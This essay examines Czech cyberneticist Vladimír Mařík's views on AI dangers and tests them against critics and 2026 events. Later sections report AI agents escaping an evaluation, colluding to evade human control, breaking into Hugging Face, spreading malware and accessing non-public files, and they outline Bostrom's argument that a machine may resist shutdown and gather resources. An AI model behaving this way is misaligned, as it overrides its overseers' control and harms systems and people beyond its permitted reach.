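# Vladimír Mařík on the dangers of AI since ChatGPT

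## Who Vladimír Mařík is and where he has spoken about AI

Vladimír Mařík, born in Prague in 1952, is a Czech cyberneticist who founded the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). He holds that artificial intelligence is a tool, "a better screwdriver" with which a clumsy user can put out an eye, and that its dangers are real but manageable if people recognise them in time. He said this on 6 March 2024 in *Budoucnost strojírenství* ("The future of mechanical engineering"), a supplement to the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny. He says AI seems mysterious because people don't understand it.

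### From factory control to CIIRC

Mařík trained as a control engineer at CTU, where he received his master's degree in 1975 and his doctorate in 1979. Control engineers make machines and industrial processes behave as intended by measuring what they do and correcting it. From 1992 to 2009 he ran the Prague research centre of Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory control systems. In 1999 he founded CTU's department of cybernetics, which he headed until 2013.

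His main interests, according to Hospodářské noviny, are AI, multi-agent and knowledge-based systems, soft computing (methods that tolerate imprecise data) and the planning and scheduling of production. In a multi-agent system, many small programs, each in charge of one machine or one order, exchange messages to divide up the work, so no central program has to compute the whole plan. A knowledge-based system draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have supplied. He still most admires this kind of AI, which is built for a defined job. In *Zničí nás roboti?* ("Will robots destroy us?"), an interview for the weekly Reflex, Bendová (2018) asked him for the greatest success he had seen in the field, and he described a cuddly robotic seal in a Japanese museum. But he reserved the words "true miracle" for production-planning software, which involves no visible robot but saves a great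 deal of human work.

Mařík had the idea for CIIRC in 2008 or 2009, according to *Vladimír Mařík*, a Czech Leaders magazine interview from about the end of 2017. He wanted an institute that would bring research teams together and connect them with industry, and he named Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Tokyo universities as his models. He put theorists and practical engineers in the same teams because he thinks the border between basic and applied research is artificial and the only real distinction is between good and bad research. In one early experiment, CIIRC wanted to run a joint test with a German partner institute that had bought 16 collaborative robots. Moving the robots to Prague would have cost too much, so CIIRC connected two of them to its Prague production line over the internet.

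CIIRC was founded in 2013 with Mařík as its director. The rector of CTU removed him in 2018, which drew a good deal of criticism, as Bendová noted, and he later served as the institute's scientific director. In a 2025 Czech Radio interview with Čabáková, *Vladimír Mařík in interview Hovory Tatiany Čabákové, Český Rozhlas*, he put the staff at over 300 researchers. The institute receives only 5 percent of CTU's budget, and most of its funding comes from research commissioned by big industrial companies. Mařík was "a bit sorry" that so little of the money was Czech.

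His current posts are less certain. CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in MM Průmyslové spektrum*, a notice from about September 2025, still calls him scientific director; Ondřej Velek now directs the institute. In March 2024 Mařík was also vice-chairman of the Czech government's Council for Research, Development and Innovation, and chairman of the board of CertiCon, a software and hardware engineering company he co-founded in 1996. CertiCon's *Hospodarske noviny*, an undated notice on the company's website, also calls him chairman of the board, but a banner above it announces that CertiCon now belongs to a company called HTEC, so his chairmanship may well have ended.

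This background gives him authority to speak about AI, but also a stake in it. He devotes more of the Hospodářské noviny interview to the Czech state's neglect of industry and research than to the dangers of AI. He complains that the country has no long-term funding for AI, and that Next-AI, a national AI centre designed by some twenty Czech specialists, failed in a funding round at the education ministry. He contrasts this with the German government, which by his figure spends two billion euros a year on AI. Because he is asking for public money for AI, he has a reason to calm public fear of it, so his reassurances need more outside checking than his warnings do. This interest does not make his assessment wrong, and he volunteers at least one threat that reflects badly on his own field, the amount of energy that AI and robots consume.

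### Real AI and "mystical" AI

Mařík already had a way of sorting claims about AI four years before ChatGPT. Bendová asked him whether a robot was a modern version of Rabbi Löw's golem, the clay servant of Prague legend, with a computer program in place of the magic formula. He answered that in a way it was, and that people speak of artificial intelligence when they cannot tell whether a reaction comes from a human or a machine, and he then divided the subject into two parts.

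Mařík defines real AI as the development of systems and algorithms that should work and react much as a person does. His examples were the control of machines and robots in factories, self-driving cars, Mars rovers, and a program inside a medical instrument that identifies cancer cells in an image. A robot is a machine with this kind of AI in it. He contrasts real AI with what he calls "mystical" or "divine" AI, the idea that some thought or substance out in the universe will instil more and more abilities in machines. He linked this idea to *The Matrix* and dismissed it as fantasy. He would count even a chip joined to living tissue and placed in a human brain as real AI, since it would still be a machine that people had programmed.

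He also told a story about how such illusions arise. At a large AI event in Prague, the organisers presented a robotic woman meant to show how far the technology had come. He said they ended up playing her voice from a tape recorder behind the scenes, and that everything about her was badly programmed.

The distinction works well against that sort of show. It works less well against the people whose warnings Bendová put to Mařík, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because they worried about where ordinary research might lead, not about powers from outside the machine. Mařík seems to have seen this, since he read them as telling humanity to stop at some limit. Superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, does not fit clearly into his scheme. It is not mystical, because it would be a product of engineering,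 but it is not a working algorithm either, because nobody has built it. He discussed it separately in the same conversation, as a vision that people should decline to pursue. He also did not use "real" to mean harmless, and he told Bendová that autonomous weapons frightened him.

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, was hard to fit into the scheme for another reason. It is generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of examples. It uses a large language model, which its developers first train to continue text and then adjust so that it answers requests. In 2018 Mařík repeatedly said that robots do what people have programmed them to do. A language model's answers result from its training, and nobody programs them in that sense.

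His wording had changed by 2024, when he told Hospodářské noviny that AI's startling behaviour comes from mathematical and logical models, which developers have tuned by mining enormous amounts of data with "entirely comprehensible algorithms". He is right about the algorithms, since the training procedure can be explained in a textbook. But this does not mean that anyone understands the model that the training produces, and he leaves out that difference when he calls AI's tools "transparent".

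### Interviews since ChatGPT

Mařík answers at length in two interviews, one in Reflex in 2018 and one that Helena Dostalová conducted for Hospodářské noviny in March 2024. Dostalová asked first about the threats, then about jobs, computer security, deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings that show people saying or doing what they did not), energy and Czech research policy. For most of his other appearances, the only public record is a short notice on CIIRC's website that gives the outlet, the subject and occasionally a quotation.

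Such notices are good evidence that he spoke about a subject but poor evidence of what he said. For example, CIIRC CTU summarised his Hospodářské noviny interview fairly, reporting that he warns of threats but thinks nobody need fear AI if people handle it correctly. But the summary leaves out deepfakes, computer security and jobs, so anyone who read only that would miss most of the dangers he named.

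Later in the spring of 2024, or in early summer, the news site Seznam.cz published an interview in which, according to the headline, he describes what to fear and what not to. CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in interview for Seznam.cz* does not name the interviewer and is undated, but the institute's numbering of its posts places it in those months.

Martina Kociánová's interview for Radio Universum was more extensive and ran in three parts. CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík's big interview for Radio Universum* lists the topics: how people perceive AI, its ethical and legal problems, technical challenges and future development, social and political effects, and regulation and certification. CIIRC posted this next to an item about flying taxis at the Paris Olympics, which suggests a date of summer 2024. CIIRC CTU's *Third part of an interview with Vladimír Mařík for Radio Universum* records the end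 of the series but gives no further detail about its content. Judging by the topics alone, this would be his most useful interview on the control of AI.

CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in Academix revue*, from December 2024, describes a conversation about Industry 4.0, which links machines, data and planning across whole factories, and about why it makes sense to invest much more in AI and robotics. The interviewer, Michal Trčka, had just published a book on AI with Mařík.

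On 27 March 2025 Mařík sat on a panel at a conference of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence. The moderator's account, *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"* (2025), reports that he stressed support for science but attributes no view on AI's dangers to him. The point was timely because Tomáš Mikolov, a well-known researcher in language modelling, left CTU that same day. A year earlier Mařík had told Hospodářské noviny that Mikolov had won no Czech grants in five years at CIIRC, and had called him "the father of ChatGPT". That description overstates Mikolov's role, because his work on neural language models came years earlier and OpenAI built ChatGPT.

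His remaining appearances in 2025 are mainly about institutions and the economy. Čabáková's programme was broadcast by mid-July and covered CIIRC's growth and Czech industry. The trade magazine MM Průmyslové spektrum ran an interview on the future of the Czech economy and how society can adapt to AI in its September issue, which was devoted to the engineering fair in Brno. Around October he appeared on Události, Czech Television's main news programme, to welcome the Czech AI Factory, a supercomputer with services for companies and public bodies. A consortium led by the technical university in Ostrava had won a European contract worth more than a billion crowns to build it. CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík speaks on Události ČT about Czech AI Factory* quotes one sentence from him, in which he calls the project "a huge tool" for carrying AI research into industry and society.

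Two more items have no date. CIIRC CTU's *Prof. Mařík as a guest of Radiožurnál* announces a radio interview with Lucie Výborná on robots, consciousness and self-driving cars. The interview may predate ChatGPT. CertiCon's *When should we start to worry about AI?* quotes him as expecting AI to imitate consciousness very plausibly but not to have it any time soon.

The dated appearances run from March 2024 to about October 2025. Mařík talks to journalists often, so the gaps in 2023 and 2026 don't prove that he said nothing in those years. His fullest statement on the dangers of AI is more than two and a half years old, and the later appearances mostly concern money, factories and research policy.

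### The book of 2024

Mařík told Hospodářské noviny that he and his colleagues had finished a book in February 2024, *Proč se nebát umělé inteligence?* ("Why not to fear artificial intelligence?"). The subtitle he gave describes the book as the views of those who have something to say on the matter. The book launched at CIIRC on 11 November 2024, with CTU rector Vojtěch Petráček as its godfather.

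CIIRC CTU's *Why not to worry about artificial intelligence?* (2024) describes a collection of independent essays against myths, exaggerated expectations and "artificially induced fears". The collection is intended for people scared by bad popular writing, students, computing professionals, and workers in industry, services and government. Mařík, Trčka and David Černý are the lead authors. Černý's lecture slides, *Existenční rizika* ("Existential risks"), list two institutes of the Czech Academy of Sciences as his workplaces. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen and Leiden University, wrote the introductory essay on Europe.

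Despite its title, the book by Mařík, Trčka and Černý gives a fair amount of space to threats. Its table of contents lists an essay by Mikolov on opportunities and threats, one by Petr Somol and Michal Pěchouček on AI and security, and one by Kamil Malinka and Anton Firc on whether deepfakes are an opportunity or a threat. Trčka writes on whether the public fears AI at all. Černý wrote the chapter on hostile superintelligence, and its argument should not be credited to Mařík merely because his name comes first on the cover.

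Mařík co-wrote the preface with Trčka and Černý and wrote or co-wrote four chapters. He wrote a short history of AI with Zdeněk Zdráhal, a history of Czech AI research with Emil Pelikán, and a chapter on AI in industrial production with Petr Kadera. He wrote the fourth, "Artificial intelligence and consciousness", alone. It is the book's last chapter, in a part titled "So why not be afraid?"

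## The dangers he considers real and the human control he asks for

Nearly every danger that Mařík calls real begins with a person using a machine to gain money or power. He described most of these dangers in 2018, when Bendová interviewed him for Reflex, and by March 2024 he had added deepfakes and AI's energy consumption. He asks for human control in response, but he explains why people need it much more clearly than who should exercise it.

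### Steering opinion, deepfakes and crime

Bendová asked Mařík whether she was fantasising when she imagined someone rich enough to buy robots and brain chips and use them to rule everybody else. He said not all that much, because the internet already let people use intelligent algorithms to gain money or influence at the expense of others. His examples ranged from the software of the Czech billionaire Janeček, which he called entirely legitimate, to fake news on Facebook and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He thought gaining an advantage this way was not very hard, because everyone without the software is "as if stupider" by comparison. He said most people who do it want money, but some want to shape how others think for political, military or other strategic ends.

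When Bendová asked whether AI might cost us a free society, Mařík said that it could, and that this was already happening because the internet made public opinion ever easier to influence. He said, "It is up to each of us whether we let ourselves be controlled." He himself stayed off Facebook at the time because it "pushes you somewhere" and he wanted a neutral channel to the world.

This remedy is weak because someone who leaves Facebook protects their own judgement but still has to live under a government elected partly by voters influenced by their feeds. It also fits poorly with the mechanism he had just described. If manipulation works because its targets are at a disadvantage, many of them won't notice it, yet he asks those same people to be vigilant.

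Deepfakes, which Mařík discussed in the March 2024 interview with Hospodářské noviny, make the problem harder. A sceptical reader can resist a false story by asking for evidence, but a deepfake is fake evidence and can mislead even someone who reasons well. His general advice in that interview was to recognise AI's dangers in time, but deepfakes are hard to recognise, and an ordinary viewer can't be expected to do it alone.

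Mařík remains concerned about crime. He named ransomware in 2018 and discussed computer security again in 2024. He describes criminals using the software, but some of his colleagues now go further. Michal Pěchouček, CTU's rector and a former technology director of the antivirus company Avast, told the magazine E15 that he had long warned that AI would one day be able to commit a cyberattack itself. "And now it is happening," he said, according to CTU (2026). According to the university's summary, he sees AI mainly as a new type of threat. Mařík would probably not put it that way, but the two men are not opponents, since Pěchouček co-wrote the security chapter in Mařík's book.

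### Jobs, isolation and energy

In 2018 Mařík thought people worried too much about jobs. When Bendová cited a forecast that robots would soon replace 40 percent of jobs, he told her not to believe such alarming reports. He said people would either do something else or share the remaining work, which would give everyone 40 percent more free time. He said Czech companies were installing robots on a large scale because trade unions were pushing up the minimum wage, and he asked her whether she could see any queues of unemployed workers. People would retrain and move to work that needs a human touch, such as services, hospitals, care of the old, education, culture and entertainment.

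This was a reasonable reading of Czech factories in 2018, when employers were short of workers, though parts of it hold up less well now. Nursing and care still have to be done in person, but much of the work in education, culture and entertainment is producing words and pictures, which generative AI also does. His argument about free time is incomplete too, because shorter hours for everyone require somebody to share out the wages along with the work, and he didn't say who would do that.

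He discussed jobs again in 2024. According to CIIRC CTU, he talked to MM Průmyslové spektrum in September 2025 about how society can adapt to AI, with sharing knowledge as the key to success. Pěchouček was blunter in the E15 interview, where he warned of a possible "brutal transformation" of the labour market.

In the Reflex interview, Mařík also worried about isolation. People increasingly talk through screens, he said, and some young people text their parents to say what they want for dinner. He had seen in Japan where this might lead. A professor of robotics there told him that his three children, all in their thirties, still lived at home, sat at their computers and would not go on dates. A Japanese princess asked Mařík whether lonely people could have a robot in place of a partner. He replied that a nation of single people living with robots would not be a happy solution. He accepted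 that a robot might satisfy somebody, but insisted that it would always be a one-sided tool, good only at what people had programmed it to do. A chatbot that can talk about almost anything is much less one-sided than the machines he had in mind, so there is more reason to worry now than when he gave the interview.

Mařík raised energy use as a danger only after ChatGPT. Unlike the other dangers on his list, it arises even when nobody misuses AI. A model run responsibly still uses power, and the more useful it is, the more people will run it. In the book by Mařík, Trčka and Černý, a chapter by Jan Zdražil and Václav Snášel presents optimisation of AI as the key to energy efficiency. This remedy should be credited to them rather than to Mařík. It is also only partial, because more efficient computation tends to attract more use, so total consumption can rise even while each answer takes less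 electricity.

### Dependence on foreign firms

No statement has turned up in which Mařík explicitly calls dependence on large foreign AI companies a danger. He has complained for years about a related weakness, the country's failure to back its own talent. He told Bendová that the state funds universities per student rather than for excellence, and that gifted young researchers leave because they cannot get past a mass of narrow-minded people. Without an elite, he said, the country would increasingly become a "montovna", an assembly plant for other people's products, and would provide services to those who have visionaries.

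Hospodářské noviny ran the 2024 interview under the heading "We lack a clear direction", with his call for the state to support research. A year later he told Čabáková he thought it was good that large corporations, which could buy research anywhere in the world, chose to buy it at his own institute, CIIRC. But he said CIIRC was not serving Czech industry as much as its founders had wished.

At the conference of 27 March 2025, other speakers came closer than Mařík to the subject of dependence. The moderator's report, *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, records only that he stressed support for science. Jan Romportl said in a keynote that Europe had just one language model of its own, the French Mistral. He compared its chances against GPT or Claude to those of Slovan Liberec, a Czech provincial football club, against Arsenal or Barcelona. Lieutenant Colonel Karel Šilinger, speaking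 for the army, raised security, and the panel discussed whether the country should build its own systems or work with partners. The moderator asked how Czechia could be a strong player if its best scientists went abroad or worked at home for foreign companies. She also doubted that the race with the United States was necessary and thought it naive to believe that pouring in money would solve everything.

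The Czech AI Factory is the largest recent response to calls like Mařík's, and he welcomed it on television. His institute benefits directly, as one of the six institutions carrying out the project. IT4Innovations' *Czech AI Factory launches* lists the institute as responsible for part of the development work.

The case for funding still has to be judged on its merits, and Mařík only half makes the best argument for it. A country that buys its AI abroad needs people at home who can test it, find its faults and tell a minister or a hospital director when not to use it. Human control depends on this expertise, which costs money, so the argument justifies paying for researchers and independent testing. It gives less support to the hope that public money will bring independence. Researchers trained at public expense can still leave, as Mikolov left CTU, and a supercomputer gives Czech companies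 somewhere to run models but no say in how foreign developers build the best ones. CIIRC itself has grown into a successful institute while foreign industry sets much of its work.

### Where a person must decide

Mařík's most vivid warning in 2018 was about autonomous weapons. He told Bendová that every general dreams of a system that recognises and destroys the enemy on the battlefield by itself, and that a factory can replace if it doesn't return. He feared that robotic soldiers would have powerful weapons and would not be completely under human control. "We should stop and say how far we will allow machine autonomy," he said. This is the nearest he comes to a general rule for human oversight. No later statement of his on such weapons has turned up.

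He did not say where the limit should lie, but his example allows only a few possibilities. Suppose an officer sends out the machine, and it identifies a figure as an enemy and fires. One possible limit would require a person to approve each target before the machine fires. That person could check whether the figure was a soldier or a farmer, and would answer for the decision. Another would let the officer set the area, time and type of target in advance and leave the rest to the machine. The officer would then answer for the order, but nobody would have judged the particular killing. Mařík's complaint that people would not be "completely" in control fits the stricter limit better. But approving each target would slow the machine down, and speed is one of the main reasons a general would want it. An officer with two seconds to approve each target would formally be in control but would not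 have time to check it.

He doesn't want a person to approve everything, though. He told Bendová that he would gladly use a car that keeps him from crashing, but not one that bullies him. A car that brakes before a collision acts faster than its driver can decide. He seems to accept this because the car serves the driver's own purpose and takes over for a moment, whereas the weapon makes an irreversible decision about somebody else. He drew a similar line for brain implants, approving of those that help a paralysed patient walk again but calling further steps towards a hybrid of human and computer "playing with fire". He said that science must hit an ethical wall somewhere.

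Mařík gives several answers about who is responsible. In 2018 he said that an expert has to prepare and set up a machine with AI in it, and that users should be able to operate it with a few taps and buttons. This is sensible for a factory robot, where the engineer answers for the design and the operator for its use. It doesn't cover a person whose face appears in a deepfake, who neither set up the tool nor used it. He put the burden of dealing with manipulation on each individual, and the burden of dealing with weapons on humanity as a whole.

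Bendová asked whether humanity is able to stop at all, and Mařík said he asked himself the same thing. He conceded that some people will always refuse because they see a chance to make money, but said the danger is so enormous that it will force humanity to stop. His own account of the internet gives little support for this. He said in the same interview that the manipulation of opinion was already happening and getting easier, and he did not claim that the danger had stopped anyone.

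Law is the usual way to secure human control. According to a CIIRC CTU notice, Mařík discussed regulation and certification with Radio Universum in 2024. The notice lists the subjects but not his positions, and no statement by him on the EU's AI Act has turned up elsewhere. Certification would suit an engineer with his background. An independent body tests a product against a published standard before anyone may sell it, as already happens with much industrial machinery. This works best when the product behaves the same way after the test as during it, which is a safer assumption for a robot arm than for a language model with thousands of possible uses.

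The AI Act, which is coming into force in stages, does part of what Mařík asked for in 2018 by requiring makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. It applies directly in Czechia, but the country also needs a national law to adapt it. ČTÚ's *AI Act v ČR*, a leaflet from the Czech telecommunications regulator, promises a minimal law with no "gold plating", meaning no national duties beyond the European ones. The regulator says this is because the public and business are strongly averse to new rules.

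A rule that a person must decide also works only if people remain able to decide. Pěchouček worries about this more than about a machine takeover. He told the magazine Hrot that the biggest danger is people gradually losing the ability to make decisions, as CTU (2026) reported in May. If he is right, a doctor or an official may still have the power to overrule a system but no longer be in the habit of checking it. Mařík's scheme, in which experts set things up and users tap buttons, could make this worse because it requires so little of the user.

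### Is AI a transparent tool?

CIIRC summarised Mařík's view in the 2024 interview as being that AI provides transparent tools and that nobody need fear it if people handle it correctly. The claim about transparency, as we saw, is true of the training algorithms but not of the trained models. The claim about handling is harder to test, because any accident can be blamed on incorrect handling. It is meaningful only if it implies that skilled people with every reason to keep control of a system will manage to do so.

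In July 2026 OpenAI failed that test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ferčíková Konečná (2026), in *Máme se připravovat na AI apokalypsu?*, an opinion piece for Deník Referendum, writes that the agents had spent three months quietly agreeing on ways around human control. She adds that agents from Anthropic and Meta also escaped from the laboratory that summer, and that escaped agents hacked other systems, created false identities and spread malware. She also writes that an OpenAI agent looking for statistics in Medicare, the Australian health system, got round the restrictions and reached non-public files.

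Even if OpenAI handled its agents incorrectly by isolating them badly, as a defender of Mařík could argue, the company had built the agents and was running the evaluation itself. If it could not handle them correctly, the advice to do so is not much use to a Czech factory or ministry. A company can also keep records of what its agents do and use them to work out what went wrong. But reading records afterwards only helps to prevent later accidents, and a supervisor has to understand what is going on in time to stop an accident as it happens.

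The amount of work that AI produces makes this harder. Pěchouček told Český rozhlas' *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* (2026) that at universities AI will to some extent be checking assignments written by another AI, which he called "a little dystopian". Anyone else with more AI output than people can read is also tempted to have one AI check another's work. The human supervisor then relies on a second model that is no easier to understand than the first.

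Ferčíková Konečná concludes that people must bring AI back under human and institutional control while there is still time. Mařík said something similar in 2018, when he wanted people to decide in advance how much autonomy to allow. That demand is sounder than the reassurance of 2024 because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the machine. People can refuse to give a system weapons or access to the open internet because they don't yet know how to supervise it.

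## His view of superintelligence and human extinction, and the replies to it

Mařík thinks a superintelligent machine would threaten humanity, but that nobody will build one for a very long time. He told Bendová both things in 2018. She began by asking whether she would live to see artificial intelligence match human intelligence. He answered that neither of them would, added "let's be glad", and cited the Dalai Lama's remark that not getting what you want is sometimes an enormous piece of luck.

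They were discussing what philosophers call existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a world in which people survive under a machine or regime that they can never remove. In his slides on the subject, Černý sorts risks by scope, intensity and probability. He ranks existential risks highest in scope, because they affect later generations, and in intensity, which he labels "terrifying". Their probability is still open to argument, and most of what Mařík said in 2018 was about that.

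### Why he expected centuries of delay

Part of his argument was about hardware. For decades manufacturers had fitted ever more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, onto each chip, a trend called Moore's law. Mařík said that AI needs this miniaturisation to develop, and that nobody can make transistors smaller than an atom. At the pace of 2018, the industry would reach that limit in ten to fifteen years, between 2028 and 2033, and processors would then stop getting smaller or faster.

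He saw another obstacle in the inorganic, lifeless material machines are made of. Scientists don't fully understand how consciousness arises even in a living person, so he asked how anyone was supposed to produce it in silicon. Two living beings can combine their genes to create a new one with a different mix of their ancestors' traits, but two chips can't produce a third. He thought consciousness reflects long-term changes in living matter and its ability to change and reproduce. People inherit abilities and archetypes from their ancestors, and he asked where machines would get them. He was inclined to think that an artificial brain able to replace the human one in every respect was unrealistic for "many more centuries".

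These claims make a stronger argument together than separately. A machine could take people's place only if it matched them across the whole of life, and only a living brain with a long line of ancestors is known to do that. Engineers can't copy the brain because they don't understand it, and they will soon be unable to make their chips any smaller. Meanwhile they build tools that each do one job, and people can choose to stop there, as Mařík thought they should. He said that surely we don't want to pursue Bostrom's vision, in which machines gradually replace us and nobody knows what is human and what is machine. He read Hawking, Bostrom and the others as telling people not to be foolish and to stop at a certain limit, because otherwise they would destroy themselves.

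The hardware argument is the weakest part of Mařík's case. He may well be right that transistors will stop shrinking, but developers have also made their models stronger by linking thousands of chips together, training on more data and finding better methods, and they can keep doing so with transistors of the same size. The brain is a counterexample, since it thinks with cells far bigger than transistors.

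His estimate of many centuries is also poorly supported. He admitted to Bendová that the gulf between living and non-living matter is so wide that no experiment could yet confirm or refute the idea of a conscious android. If so, nobody can say whether one is near or far off. Černý's slides mention the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the date 11 September 1933. On that day Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that an expert's long forecast is worth little when nobody understands the obstacle. It doesn't show that superintelligence is near, since plenty of sceptics about other inventions turned out to be right.

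Mařík also got some facts wrong. He said that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted in 2005 that machines would equal human intelligence in 2045, had later moved the date to 2085, and had then stopped expecting it this century. Kurzweil's 2005 book put human-level AI at 2029 and kept 2045 for the "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. Kurzweil repeated both dates in a 2024 book. Mařík also reassured Bendová that research was not even heading towards the kind of intelligence she feared, though a few months earlier OpenAI had published a charter that committed it to trying to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

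### What he has said since ChatGPT

It isn't clear whether Mařík still thinks conscious AI is centuries away. In 2024 he still described AI to Hospodářské noviny as a tool. His book against fear of AI, published that year, has a chapter on consciousness, so he probably still thought that consciousness matters to how much there is to fear. CertiCon quotes him as saying that AI will not be conscious "anytime soon", which is more cautious than "many centuries", but the remark is undated, so it isn't evidence that he changed his mind.

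The public argument about extinction peaked in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No comment from Mařík has turned up on the letter, the statement or the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to CIIRC CTU, he discussed future developments with Radio Universum, where such a comment would have fitted naturally.

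Černý and Wiedermann, two of his co-authors on the 2024 book, did respond to the letter. In *Opravdu se máme bát umělé inteligence?* ("Should we really be afraid of artificial intelligence?"), a paper in a volume for physics teachers, they grant that ChatGPT has extraordinary abilities and arouses great fears. But they write that well-known "technopessimists" who regard AI as humanity's last invention are warming their own soup on the fire, a Czech idiom for turning a commotion to one's own advantage. In *Should we be afraid of artificial intelligence?*, they compare AI to an axe, which can chop wood or injure somebody. A brochure from CEVAST, a Czech centre that studies values in science and technology, attributes the risk to people's passivity and their failure to reform education so that they can keep up. It recommends "algorithmic literacy", the habits and attitudes that people need to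 use AI safely and well.

This is close to Mařík's own position, and it is sensible advice for most of the dangers on his list. But it doesn't settle the question of extinction, because an AI agent, unlike an axe, keeps acting after its user has looked away. Černý at least takes the possibility of extinction seriously enough to examine it in detail, in his chapter "Terra incognita between current AI and hostile artificial superintelligence" in the 2024 book.

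### Does a dangerous machine have to feel anything?

When asked what machines might do, Mařík tended to talk about whether they have feelings. When Bendová asked whether an artificial brain would equal the human one by 2085, he asked in what respect. He said machines were already ahead in calculating speed and physical strength, but none had ever shown an emotion, and "a robot feels nothing." Some companies claimed to have robots with emotions, he added, but people had programmed those robots too.

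He could be right about that and still be wrong about the danger. Jaroslav Malík's *Superinteligence a problém kontroly* ("Superintelligence and the problem of control"), a Czech philosophy paper on whether the problem is real or a pseudo-problem, defines superintelligence by competence, as a system that can do whatever a person can do, and do it better. Malík draws on writers, including Bostrom, who see it as a super-optimiser, a system that is extremely good at finding the actions that bring about a given result. Bostrom notes that such a system need not be conscious. A chess program already works in roughly this way, and it can take your queen without any wish to hurt you.

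A defender of Mařík could answer that a machine without feelings has no ambition either. People seek power because evolution gave them drives, and a chip has no such history. Bostrom replies to this argument with several ideas that Černý also lists in his slides. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine need not have sensible aims. Bostrom also describes instrumental goals, which are useful for nearly every purpose. A machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do the task better with more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to avoid the off switch and gather resources, even if it feels nothing about either. Finally, a machine can fulfil its goal perversely, by doing what the instruction says instead of what people meant. In Bostrom's example, a machine ordered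 to make people smile paralyses their faces into a grin.

These arguments concern a machine that doesn't exist, but there is now some evidence from machines that do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and concluded in August 2026 that the agents had coordinated without permission, mainly, it seems, to learn how their evaluation was scored. METR didn't need to know whether the agents felt curious to reach this conclusion. Their behaviour fits Bostrom's account of instrumental goals better than it fits the picture of a tool that waits for its user, though it falls far short of an attempt to take power over humanity.

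Jan Romportl, who works on AI at the philosophy department of the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen, starts from almost the same premise as Mařík but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *We'll never know if AI has consciousness, says Jan Romportl*, Dobrovolná (2025) reports that he thinks nobody will ever know whether an AI is conscious, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that human values rest on our biological nature, and that people are now creating a non-biological intelligence more competent than they are. Unless it is inherently in line with human values, he says, that is "probably the end for humanity". Mařík asked where machines would get what people inherit from their ancestors and took the lack of an answer as a reason why they won't equal us, whereas Romportl worries that they will surpass us without it.

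Romportl therefore wants AI to remain a tool, as Mařík does, but he sees a moral problem with this. People might be deliberately creating a conscious being and making it their permanent slave. If consciousness requires living matter, as Mařík believes, a silicon machine can't suffer from its servitude and the dilemma disappears, though the machine would be just as dangerous.

### Do its abilities stay narrow?

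Mařík's claim that a robot will always be a one-sided tool matters more, because if it is true, no machine can replace people in general, whatever it feels. He told Bendová that a well-programmed robot could cook dinner, provide passionate sex or take notes at a conference, but would only ever be able to do "something". He thought brain implants would be similarly one-sided. A chip might in theory turn Bendová into a genius at crosswords or an Olympic athlete, he said, but it would weaken her other abilities, and she would no longer be able to cook svíčková (beef in cream sauce) or lead an ordinary married life.

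This was a fair description of the machines around him in 2018. A team from his institute had recently come second in Amazon's worldwide chatbot contest, which 110 universities entered, and chatbots then could do little except chat. Large language models are different because their developers don't program them for one job. The same model can draft a contract and find a fault in software. It also acquires some of what Mařík thought machines couldn't inherit, because its training text records much of what earlier generations learned.

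In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR measures AI models by their "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long skilled people need for it. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that pace it would grow roughly tenfold in a year.

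These figures have limits that favour Mařík's view. The tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with answers that METR can check. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so a person still needs to inspect the result of three days' work. Success on software tasks also does not show that a robot can cook svíčková. But a task that takes a skilled person days usually requires planning, noticing mistakes and changing course, which a one-sided tool in Mařík's sense could not do. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

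So the premise that AI stays narrow now looks weak, at least for work that people do on a computer, and the forecast of many centuries has lost much of its support. METR's results don't bear on his premise about consciousness, because they measure only what a model gets done. They don't refute his forecast for transistors either, because the models improved before the dates he gave, which are still in the future.

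Pěchouček sees the same breadth at CTU. He told Český rozhlas in November 2026 that mathematics is "under brutal attack" from AI, and CTU now has to work out how to keep the tools from making young scientists superficial and depriving them of deep understanding. Mathematics is very different from the production planning that Mařík admired, where people build a program for one defined problem.

Breadth becomes even more important when considering "speed superintelligence", a concept Malík takes from Bostrom that means a human-level mind that works much faster. Mařík told Bendová that machines had already overtaken people in speed, and he treated this as a minor concession because he thought they could use that speed only for narrow jobs. The concession is no longer minor if machines become as broad as people and keep their speed, because they would then be speed superintelligences.

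### Would people stop in time?

If technical obstacles don't hold AI back, Mařík's case depends on his hope that the danger itself will force people to stop. The 2023 letter was a modest test of that hope, and the leading companies kept developing stronger models after it.

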